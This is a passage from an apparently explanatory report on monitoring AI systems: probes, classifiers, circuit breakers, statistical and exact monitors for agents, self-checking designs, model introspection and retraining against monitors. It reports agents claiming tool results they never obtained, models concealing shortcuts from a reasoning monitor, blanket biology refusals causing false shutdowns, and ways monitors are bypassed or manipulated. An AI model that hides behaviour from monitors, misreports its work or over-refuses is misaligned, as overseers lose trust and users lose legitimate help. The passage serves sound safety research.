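Anthropic's original 2025 system refused 0.38% of traffic, far more than any system in the table. The probe's main benefit was to cut the two-stage system's compute by a factor of about eight, while the refusal rate rose slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%.

The probe also provides information that a language-model classifier does not. On recorded attempts to obtain harmful answers, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with one classifier's worked better than averaging two classifiers' scores, even though running two classifiers required more computation. Monitors, like voting modules, are more useful together when they make different mistakes, and here the classifier reads text while the probe reads activations.

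The 0.05% rate is an average over traffic that mostly has nothing to do with weapons, and a chemist would see more false alarms than a novelist. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the original system, reports false alarms on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general exam but on 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did, which is one reason to have a second stage check its alarms. The Gemini figures come from a harsher test, whose ordinary prompts were all about coding, the everyday subject closest to cyberattacks. The two companies' false-alarm rates therefore don't show whose probe is better.

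All of these figures concern misuse, where the model works as designed and the user asks for something dangerous. The same method could look for faults in a component, such as a planner inventing citations, but it would need labelled examples of those faults, and the error rates could be quite different.

### What newer models use

Anthropic has kept the two-stage design. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic for cyberattacks and sends what it flags to a trained language-model classifier. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's systems also have two stages, but the first is a low-compute filter for dangerous topics.

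Newer systems sometimes respond to an alarm by sending the request to another model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched its more capable model Claude Fable 5, it arranged for Claude Opus 4.8 to answer requests on some topics. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a biology alarm now sends the request to Opus 5, which can give less help to someone planning a weapon. The system halts Fable 5 for that one request, and the user still gets an answer.

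Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was delaying the model by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the rules that define harmful requests and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests. It also checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful requests and those with both peaceful and military uses. If the classifier does still flag them, most of the earlier fallbacks were false shutdowns, which the company had accepted in advance. These affected people who wanted to understand a lab result as well as professional biologists, whose research questions often still go to Opus 5.

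Unlike a detector of unusual activity, a trained classifier also depends on a definition of harm, which can change. For Opus 5, Anthropic stopped blocking searches for security flaws in source code, which help programmers fix their own software, but still blocks them in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more. Anthropic made a similar exception for Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in those fields can apply to use Mythos 5.2. A company can offer one model on different terms if the safeguards are separate from the model's weights.

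Separate classifiers may also become faster to run. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes a chip designed for small language models and estimates that a safety classifier on it would return a result within a millisecond, about 38 times faster than on a current Nvidia processor. Nobody has manufactured the chip yet. A probe would still need less computation, but engineers have to train a new one whenever the monitored model's activations change, whereas they can reuse a text classifier across models.

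### Three kinds of circuit breaker

Engineers use the term "circuit breaker" for three different things, and only two of them detect anything while the system is running.

An electrical circuit breaker is a switch that opens by itself when too much current flows through it. The excess current either heats a metal strip until it bends or strengthens an electromagnet, and this releases the switch. The circuit then stays off until someone closes the switch again. The breaker measures only the current, so it can protect the wiring from overheating, whatever the cause, without identifying the faulty appliance.

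In software, a circuit breaker is a small program between a component and a service that the component calls. It has three states:

- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts the failures.
- **Open:** after too many failures, the breaker rejects every call at once, so the caller doesn't waste time waiting and the failing service gets no new work.
- **Half-open:** after a set time, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes, and if they fail, it opens again.

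As in electrical wiring, "closed" means that everything is working. In the research assistant, a breaker between the planner and the retriever might open after five timeouts in a row, and the planner could then immediately tell the user that the search is unavailable. The breaker would stay closed if the retriever promptly returned papers about the wrong drug, because each call would count as a success. Designers could make the breaker more sensitive by counting a probe's alarm as a failed call.

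The third meaning comes from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses "circuit breakers" for a family of methods that monitor or change a language model's internal representations, the patterns of activations that stand for what it is processing. The method it tests, representation rerouting, changes the representations through training but does not monitor them.

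| | What triggers it | What it interrupts | How normal work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical breaker | Too much current | The current | Somebody closes the switch |
| Software breaker | Too many failed calls | Calls to one service | Trial calls succeed |
| Representation rerouting | No trigger; training has changed the weights | The model's ability to continue a harmful answer | Nothing to reset |

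### Representation rerouting

The method starts with two copies of a model. One stays frozen as a reference, and the other gets a small set of extra trainable weights. Zou and colleagues use two collections of text. The first contains harmful material, often an assistant's harmful answer without the request that led to it, so that the model learns to react to what it is writing rather than to the wording of the request. The second contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous, plus some proper refusals for models that already refuse harmful requests.

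Each collection has its own loss, a number that training tries to reduce. For harmful text, the loss compares the direction of the activations in the two copies:

*L*ₛ = max(0, cos(*r*, *r*′)).

Here *r* is the list of activations in the frozen copy, *r*′ is the list in the trained copy, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. If *r* is (3, 4) and *r*′ is (6, 8), they point in the same direction and the loss is 1. If training moves *r*′ to (4, −3), the two are at right angles and the loss is 0. Moving it further, to (−3, −4), leaves the loss at 0, because the formula treats negative cosines as zero. A right angle is enough because the aim is to make the new activations useless for continuing the harmful text.

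For benign text, the loss is the straight-line distance between the two lists:

*L*ᵣ = ‖*r* − *r*′‖.

A second loss increases whenever benign representations move, so it keeps them where they were. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the rerouting loss. All the weight is on the rerouting loss at first, then shifts steadily until the two are weighted equally. Training therefore focuses first on changing the harmful representations, then increasingly on preserving the benign ones.

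After this training, a model that begins a harmful answer tends to produce incoherent text. Zou and colleagues tested two models on plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Rerouting reduced the average rate at which the models complied from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. An older method, which trains a model against known attacks, reduced Mistral's rate to 31.7%. It also lowered Mistral's score on a conversation benchmark from 7.60 to 6.00, while rerouting lowered it to 7.53.

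These were strong results for 2024, on models that are small by today's standards. Later assessments are more cautious. Kramár and colleagues cite 2025 research in which people could bypass most existing safeguards if they knew how those safeguards worked, and probes and classifiers share that limitation.

For a system that monitors its own parts, the lack of a runtime detector matters more than the exact percentages. Zou and colleagues write that the method interrupts the model, but it doesn't compare a score with a threshold or send a signal to the program that runs the model. In the four-step design, representation rerouting therefore belongs with refusals. If the research assistant's planner had this training and stopped partway through a question about overdoses, the log would contain only garbled text, which a software bug could also have produced. The designers couldn't count such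 interruptions from the log or work out how many were false, and nothing would trigger the system's fallback. They could add a probe that detects the rerouted state and raises an alarm. Otherwise they would have to find the interruptions by running the original model on the same questions and comparing the answers.

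## Monitoring an agent's steps while it works

Developers can use a probe only if they have access to the model's activations. Many developers of agents don't. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps and calls tools along the way, and the model often runs on the servers of a company such as Google or OpenAI. The company returns only the model's text and sometimes the probability of each token, so a monitor has to work from that output and the agent's actions.

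### What a monitor can observe from outside

At each step, a monitor for the research assistant can record what the planner wrote, which tool it called, what the tool returned, whether the call caused an error and how long the step took. It can also read any reasoning the planner writes down, although that text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. These records clearly show when a planner repeats a search or ignores a string of errors.

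Token probabilities show how uncertain the model was about its wording, but a monitor may not need them. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) found that a monitor separated failing runs from healthy ones just as well without them in four sets of agent runs. Dubey also left response times out of the released version because they depend on the machine.

Developers can also gauge a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and checking how much the answers vary. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, did this with agents that use websites, asking for the next action ten times at every step. One agent had to set a date in January 2030 and clicked the wrong calendar button. Three steps later, its ten answers included seven different things to click. This method requires more computation, and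 simple counts of loops, repeated actions and errors usually predicted failure better.

### Adding up small deviations

An agent can go wrong gradually. Suppose the user asks about a drug's side effects, and the planner's searches drift towards the manufacturer's share price. Each search is similar to the one before, so a monitor that checks every step separately may never raise an alarm.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one step to the next. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting industrial output. If *z*ₜ measures how unusual step *t* is, in standard deviations above the healthy average, the sum is

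*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*),

starting from 0. The monitor subtracts the allowance *k* at every step so that ordinary variation doesn't build up, and it raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. In this example, *k* is 0.5, the threshold is 4, and the planner starts to drift at step 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score *z* | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
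| Sum *S* | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

The highest score is 1.6, so a rule that halts the planner at a score of 3 would not stop it here. If healthy scores follow a normal distribution, about one healthy step in 18 scores higher than 1.6. The sum passes 4 at step 10. A single odd step has less effect, because a score of 3 adds only 2.5 to the sum and five average steps bring it back to zero. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long healthy stretch doesn't delay the detection of a later fault.

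The drift in this example raises the average score to 1.25, so the sum grows by about 0.75 per step and takes six steps to pass 4. A higher threshold would make false alarms less frequent but delay detection. If the drift raised the average only to 0.4, which is less than the allowance, the sum would keep falling back towards zero and might never trigger an alarm.

The sum doesn't identify what caused a change either. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several possible causes, including the users' prompts, the model, the retrieval system and the tools. Halting the planner would not help if the retrieval system had changed.

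### Which faults Dubey's monitor caught

Dubey built a monitor around the CUSUM and tested it on 2,823 episodes, each a complete run of an agent on a task. The monitor describes each step with three groups of numbers, covering its text, token uncertainty and action. For each group, small neural networks predict the next step from the steps so far, and the size of their error feeds a CUSUM. The alarm depends on the largest of the three sums, so the other numbers don't mask a change in the four uncertainty numbers. Dubey trained the networks only on healthy episodes, which took 1.7 seconds, and used other healthy episodes to set the threshold. Monitoring adds less than a millisecond per step.

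The agents ran on two sizes of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all weak models by the standards of late 2026. Dubey inserted most of the faults, so the step at which each of those began is known. The table covers nine sets of episodes, and not every set contains every fault.

| Inserted fault | Share of faulty episodes caught |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48–100% |
| A cascade of tool errors | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
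| An abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Garbled tool results | 5–50% |
| A wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor mainly caught changes in what the agent did. If the retriever returns a paper about the wrong drug, the planner reads and summarises it as usual, so the monitor has little to detect. Dubey therefore added nine measurements of the tool results themselves, such as how closely a result resembles the query. Detection of faulty behaviour rose from 74% to 79% and detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58%, but the monitor still misses wrong numbers that look plausible.

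A CUSUM also needs time to build up. Dubey applied the monitor to 1,882 runs from another project, where 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first fault. At a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy episodes, the monitor caught fewer than 5% of the failures.

The monitor did poorly on failures that arose naturally. Of 30 episodes without inserted faults, 11 failed, seven of them because the agent stopped early. The monitor could not detect this, but a five-line check for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven. In three other failures, the agent made up a count, and the monitor caught only one of these. Even after Dubey refitted it to runs at the same temperature, the monitor raised false alarms on 36% of healthy episodes, far too many for a system that halts its components.

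Quiet failures are common elsewhere too. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied 660 runs of customer-service agents, of which 596 failed. In 89% of the failures, the agent gave up while the goal was still within reach. Counting steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.716, while comparing the text with that of successful runs gave 0.551, barely better than guessing. A detector that used activations reached 0.787. A more elaborate monitor should at least beat the step count, because otherwise it may only be measuring the length of the run.

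Using a second language model to judge the agent gave mixed results. The judge that Naagarajan and Streif tested labelled 99% of the runs as failures. Dubey's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55% of faults with 5% false alarms. It detected every change of goal but only 18% of corrupted content.

Monitors can also learn from records of past failures. The best version by Pan and colleagues caught about 44% of failures when allowed to halt 20% of successful runs, but at most 24% when allowed to halt only 5%. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) caught 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark, with a target false-alarm rate of 10% per episode. Some older methods in the same comparison caught as many, but only just before the run ended, too late to save much. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) therefore counts an alarm as a warning only if it comes before the failure begins,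 and compares its timing with that of random alarms.

### Moving a monitor to another model

Dubey's monitor relies on a record of how one agent behaves when it is healthy. Dubey fitted it to Qwen 2.5 7B and then used it on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and plan for inserting faults. On Llama, its AUROC was 0.527, about as good as guessing, and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy episodes. When Dubey refitted it to healthy Llama episodes, its AUROC rose to 0.885. The faults were detectable in Llama, but the original monitor had been comparing Llama with Qwen's normal behavior.

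A change in the agent's surroundings can cause false alarms. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes a monitor that records the normal ranges of simple statistics, such as how often objects in a video game move or vanish. The monitor raised alarms in 94% of the cases where a program failed after a change, but also in 71% of the cases where the program kept working. Without a change, it raised alarms in only 2.6% of episodes.

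Refitting the monitor requires runs that are actually healthy. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the quality of long dialogues began to fall at the first turn, so the period used to define normal behaviour already included the decline. The research assistant's developers would have to refit the monitor whenever their provider replaced the model, and they would have little reason to trust an alarm until they had collected and reviewed new healthy episodes.

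### Checking answers against tool results

A monitor can detect some faults without a threshold or examples of healthy runs. Suppose the tools return three trials with 120, 200 and 280 patients, and the assistant writes that 620 people took part. A short program can add up the tool results, get 600 and flag the answer.

Dubey compared a check of this kind with the statistical monitor on the same episodes.

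| | Check of totals | Statistical monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 60% | 54% |
| Healthy episodes flagged | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 (17%) |

The set contained fewer than 60 failures, so the gap between 60% and 54% is three or four episodes. The difference in false alarms is much clearer, although a true rate of nearly 5% could still produce none in 63 episodes. Dubey had also written the checks after looking at failures in this set. On 120 later episodes with new tasks, the unchanged check caught 54% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy episodes.

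A second check, which confirms that the agent made every call the task requires, raised the share of failures caught to 96% in the first set and 93% in the second. Both checks also worked on Llama without adjustment, catching all 110 failures and flagging none of the 10 healthy episodes. But somebody has to list the required calls, which is easy when the task is to add up a fixed set of prices and hard when it is an open research question.

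Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, applies exact checks to an agent's decision that it has finished. The agent may stop only if every required claim cites a tool record and a program can recompute the claimed value from that record. In 66 runs that started with incomplete evidence, the agent never stopped without support, while an existing controller let it do so in 40 of 66. The agent finished about the same number of tasks with either system. Most of the faults in this test broke conditions that the program checks, so the perfect score is only weak evidence that the method would catch faults nobody foresaw.

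Agents also report results from tools they never called. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The main cause was that the test software let a model write a tool call and a final answer together, then accepted the answer without running the call. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the program that runs the tools issues a receipt for every call, signed with a key the model doesn't have. Comparing the agent's claims with the receipts exposed 94% of invented calls and 88% of wrong counts, though Basu had inserted these errors deliberately.

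An exact comparison can still raise many false alarms if it parses free text poorly. Gurram tested a rule that withheld any answer containing a number absent from the tool results. For one model, only 24% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers, so withholding answers at random would have worked better. This was partly because the rule treated list numbering and fragments of dates as figures to verify.

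### Rolling back and trying again

Dubey also tested whether an alarm could lead to a correct answer. For each of the 55 wrong episodes the checks had flagged, Dubey returned the agent to the last step at which it gathered facts, then let it continue with one of several messages.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| No new information | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
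| A general request to check again | 36% |
| The check's finding, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

An agent that tries again sometimes succeeds by luck, so the 16% is the baseline for judging the other results. Only the 45% is still statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Of the 55 messages with values, 26 contained the correct total, yet they worked no better than naming the check. Across all 120 episodes, naming the check raised task success from 52% to 73%. It turned 25 failures into successes and spoiled no correct runs, because the checks had flagged none of them.

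These are small numbers from weak models, on tasks where a program can recompute the answer. Rollback also can't repair a broken tool, since the second attempt gets the same bad result. In a separate test with 25 episodes and five kinds of inserted fault, a retry fixed four of the five changes of goal and none of the other faults.

Interventions do more harm when they interrupt correct runs. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a model that predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When its alarms triggered a rollback or a warning, one agent's success on multi-step questions fell from 64% to below 39%. If *p* is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that it recovers and *d* the share of successes that it spoils, success changes by

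*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

In Dubey's test, *d* was zero, so every recovery was a gain. In a pilot with simulated household tasks, Vasudev and colleagues measured an *r* of about 12% and a *d* of about 56%. At those rates, intervening could help only if more than 82% of tasks would otherwise fail.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to detect loops and skipped stages, such as submitting a program without testing it. An alarm prompts a stronger model to suggest the next step. On one set of software problems, this raised the share solved by 5 to 15 percentage points. Having the stronger model give advice every five steps, without the rules, raised it by 2 to 13 points, so the stronger model accounted for much of the gain.

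### What exact checks can and cannot replace

Developers can replace a statistical monitor with exact checks wherever they can write down what a correct run must contain or avoid. These checks can cover actions as well as totals. Huang and colleagues tested five rules for a retail agent and found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes.

But an answer can match a tool result and still be wrong. Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester, and the share of wrong answers rose from 52% to 75%. If the question was about London, an answer that copies Manchester's temperature is wrong even though it matches the tool result. The research assistant's damaged index would cause the same problem unless another check compared the drug names.

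Exact checks also miss any fault that nobody wrote a rule for, but a statistical monitor may catch some of these. On an outside benchmark of unsafe runs, Dubey's monitor caught 51% of the runs in which the agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% of those involving inaccurate information.

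## Whether an untrusted system can police itself

A design that distrusts every part also has to distrust its monitors. This is the basis of an objection to self-monitoring:

1. Any component of the system may be faulty.
2. The monitor is a component, and it often has the same weights or training as the components it observes.
3. A flaw that makes a component misbehave may therefore also keep the monitor from raising an alarm.
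4. A second monitor that checks the first may have the same flaw, and so may a third.

If all four steps hold, the alarm may fail exactly when the system needs it.

### How much of the objection holds

Designers choose to assume that any part of the system could be faulty, but this doesn't imply that all parts are faulty at once. Fault-tolerant designs always assume a limit on the number of simultaneous faults, and their guarantees don't hold beyond it.

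The second step is true of many current systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. But a monitor can also be a timer or a program that adds up totals, neither of which shares weights with the planner.

A probe is a borderline case, because it has its own weights but reads the monitored model's activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told several Claude models to write a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations moved towards the pattern for that word, and also did when the prompt only offered a reward for thinking about it. A model can therefore influence what a probe measures, although none of the models in this experiment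 was trying to evade one.

The third step depends on how many flaws the monitor shares with the planner. Suppose the planner makes a serious mistake on 1% of steps and the monitor misses 5% of mistakes, regardless of their cause. One step in 2,000 then contains an undetected mistake. If instead half the mistakes come from a shared flaw, and the monitor misses all of those and 5% of the rest, undetected mistakes occur on about one step in 190, roughly ten times as often, although the monitor still catches nearly half of all mistakes. Choosing a monitor from another company may not remove the overlap, because models from different companies make many of the same errors.

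The fourth step assumes that each new monitor is as hard to trust as the last. Circuit designers have shown that this isn't always true.

### Circuits that expose their own faults

A simple comparison circuit has one output wire, which carries 0 while two signals agree and 1 when they differ. If the wire sticks at 0, the circuit can no longer raise an alarm, and its output is the same as when the signals agree.

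Self-checking circuits avoid this by sending each bit on two wires that should always carry opposite values. The pairs 01 and 10 are valid, while 00 and 11 indicate a fault. A checker that combines two such pairs, (*a*, *a*′) and (*b*, *b*′), also has two output wires:

*f* = (*a* AND *b*) OR (*a*′ AND *b*′)

*g* = (*a* AND *b*′) OR (*a*′ AND *b*)

If both input pairs are valid, the checker's outputs *f* and *g* differ. If *a* and *a*′ are both 1, then *f* and *g* are both 1, which signals an alarm. The checker also exposes its own faults. If *f* sticks at 1, the output is 11 the next time it should be 01.

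Engineers call a circuit totally self-checking if it is both fault-secure and self-testing for a stated list of faults. It is fault-secure if no fault on the list can turn a valid input into a wrong output that looks valid. It is self-testing if every fault on the list produces an invalid output for at least one input that occurs in normal work. The guarantee also assumes that faults arrive one at a time, with enough normal work in between to expose each one. For example, if output *f* sticks at 1 and output *g* sticks at 0 before any input has revealed the first fault, the circuit permanently outputs 10, which is valid.

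A part can therefore monitor itself if its designers know which faults to expect and can recognise every wrong output as invalid. Neither condition holds for a language model. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws that training can produce, and a sentence that states the wrong dose is as valid as one that states the right dose. Designers of AI systems can still copy the circuit's all-is-well signal, because a stuck wire can't keep producing it.

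### Separate questioners

A monitor may also be easier to trust than the component it checks, because checking an answer can be simpler than producing it. For example, the exact checks on an agent's totals are short programs that could not produce the answers they check. Some checks, however, are no simpler than the original task. A checker would have to repeat the planner's search to confirm that it overlooked no relevant trial.

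Yudkowsky described a version of this idea for AI, which he calls "separate questioners", in a list of principles for a limited system that he included in a work of fiction. For example, one component plans only a day ahead, and another checks whether the plan would have effects over the next year. The second component outputs yes or no, and the system doesn't use that answer to shape its plans.

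Yudkowsky also requires the questioner to use a different algorithm from any safety check inside the planner. Every plan that leaves the planner has already passed the internal check, so running the same check again would catch nothing new.

He allows the questioner somewhat more cognitive power than the planner, because the questioner can only set off simple warnings. The forum contributor, by contrast, wanted only simple microprocessors as watchdogs. A simple questioner is easier to trust but may not understand the plan, and one powerful enough to understand it may be as hard to trust as the planner. Restricting the questioner to yes or no makes trust less of a problem, because a faulty questioner can pass a bad plan or stop a good one but can't write its own.

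Many agents break Yudkowsky's rule by trying again after a rejection. Suppose a questioner passes 1% of unsafe plans and the planner keeps proposing new unsafe ones. The chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Repeated attempts therefore select for plans the questioner fails to understand. Halting the planner after a few rejections would prevent this.

### Ending the regress

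Designers can treat a missing response from a monitor as a fault. In the research assistant, the tool caller could send an e-mail only after the monitor issued a new approval for that message. If the monitor crashed, the e-mail would not be sent.

A monitor that approves everything provides no protection. Designers can detect this by planting cases with known faults among the real ones. Suppose a healthy monitor catches 90% of planted faults and a damaged one catches 50%. If the designers replace any monitor that catches fewer than 15 of 20, they will wrongly replace a healthy one about 1% of the time and keep a damaged one about 2% of the time. The test covers only the kinds of fault they thought to plant, and a monitor that can tell planted cases from real ones may do well on the test and badly in use.

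Something still has to verify the approvals and block unapproved messages. That part can be very small, since it only has to check a signature and a message number. Engineers can test such a program exhaustively or prove it correct. In 2009, researchers completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. This task needs far less code. The proof assumed that the hardware worked and that some other software was correct, so the chain of systems checking other systems ends in a few explicit assumptions. A proof of this kind can guarantee that no e-mail goes out without approval, but not that the monitor withholds approval from a harmful one.

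### When the monitor is the faulty part

A faulty monitor can also halt healthy components. This is more likely if the system treats a monitor's silence as a fault, because every monitor crash then stops some work. Adding monitors can reduce either missed faults or false alarms, depending on how many monitors must agree. The table assumes that each monitor misses 1% of faulty cases and raises an alarm on 1% of healthy ones, independently of the others.

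| Rule for halting | Faulty cases missed | Healthy cases halted |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor decides | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two can halt | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Monitors that share training will do worse than the table suggests.

A monitor that can only halt components still has some control over what the system produces. If it halts the retriever whenever a search returns unfavourable trials of one drug, the assistant's summary will favour that drug, even if every sentence in it is true. An attacker could cause the same bias by putting text on a web page that makes the monitor halt the retriever.

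Designers can check whether a monitor is halting healthy components by planting healthy cases along with faulty ones and by testing each component after a halt. If one retriever passes its tests after an alarm, it may have had a temporary fault. If ten halted components in a row pass, the monitor is more likely to be at fault, and the designers should halt it and switch to a fallback monitor.

### Asking a model about its own state

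A language model would need no separate monitor if it could detect a disturbance in its own activations and report it. Anthropic's experiments, first published in 2025, tested this ability with concept injection. Researchers record the activations that go with a word such as "bread", add that pattern to the model's activations during another task, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. They know what they changed, so they can check the model's answer.

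Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, though its false-report rate could still be nearly 3%. The results depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only two of the 50 answers after an injection suggested that it had detected the concept.

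Other researchers raised the detection rate in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes removing the direction in a model's activations that produces refusals. The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to deny having internal states, which would suppress true reports along with false ones. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues gave a model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues asked three small models which of ten positions in a text had changed, with "none" as another option.

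| Test | Correct reports after a change | False reports without a change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 0% |
| Same model, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 32B, no document (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 0.3% | Baseline |
| Same model, with the document | 39.9% | 0.6 points above baseline |
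| Three small models locating a change (Zou, Sun and colleagues) | 44–66% | 11–37% |

These rates come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models. Zou, Sun and colleagues also used only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

Some of the successes may have simpler explanations. According to *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), an injection can make a model more likely to say yes in general, which would fully account for its apparent success on yes-or-no questions. Lindsey checked for this in Claude by asking unrelated questions and found no such shift. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these as injections too. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models were responding to something being unusual,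 not specifically to tampering.

A general sign of trouble can still be useful to a monitor, but it gives little guidance on what to halt. If a strange web page caused the alarm, the retriever may need attention, but if the planner itself has changed, it would need replacing. Models are also poor at describing what changed. The models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) often detected that a concept had been injected but named the wrong one.

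*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), the largest test, took more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models and found no ability to report when a run had been altered. The models' reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, no better than guessing. In the two models that Ferrara also tested with a linear probe on the same activations, the probe detected the change with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model trained specifically to report such changes classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones correctly. The activations contained the information, but without that training the models' answers did not reflect it.

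In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues tracked the gap between what a probe could detect inside a model and what the model could report as it was trained. They altered one of nine sentences internally and asked the model which one it was. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of this stage of training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%, so a model can learn to report such a change. But the model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the change a few layers later. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injected "pain" states changed how models behaved and remained readable in their activations, but the models' reports barely differed from those in control runs.

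An October 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, calls the overall evidence for privileged access "mixed". For a system that halts its parts, a probe is the better choice when developers can read the activations. A self-report could serve as an extra alarm, but the lack of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. All these experiments use artificial disturbances, whereas a flaw from training is part of a model's normal state.

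When asked about its behaviour, a model that misunderstands the rules can report its actions accurately and still raise no alarm. AISI found that when models acknowledged actions that its researchers count as cheating, they often described those actions as allowed, possibly because they misunderstood the rules.

### Retraining until the alarms stop

Developers who see an alarm will usually try to fix its cause. If they keep retraining until the alarms stop, they may remove the faults or only the signs that the monitor detects.

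Suppose developers have 1,000 versions of a planner, of which 200 are faulty, and a monitor that catches 90% of the faulty ones. They discard the 180 that raise alarms. Of the remaining 820 versions, 20 are faulty, so the faulty share falls from 20% to 2.4%, but the monitor can't detect any of those 20. Its 90% detection rate applied only to the original 1,000 versions. Wentworth warns about the same effect, in which developers select for failures that do not show.

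Training a system against its monitor can be worse than discarding the versions the monitor flags, because training reinforces any change that raises the reward. If hiding a fault takes a smaller change than removing it, training may produce a version that hides the fault before it produces one without it.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model of that name, describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The run was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually accompany shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

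If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that only searched the reasoning for such terms would have recorded a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though the evidence comes from one small run. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

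Developers can reduce the pressure on components to evade the monitor by using its alarms to halt them but not to train them. The pressure returns if developers choose the next model by counting alarms. It also returns if they train on completed tasks, because the monitor has removed the shortcuts it detected and training still rewards the ones it missed.

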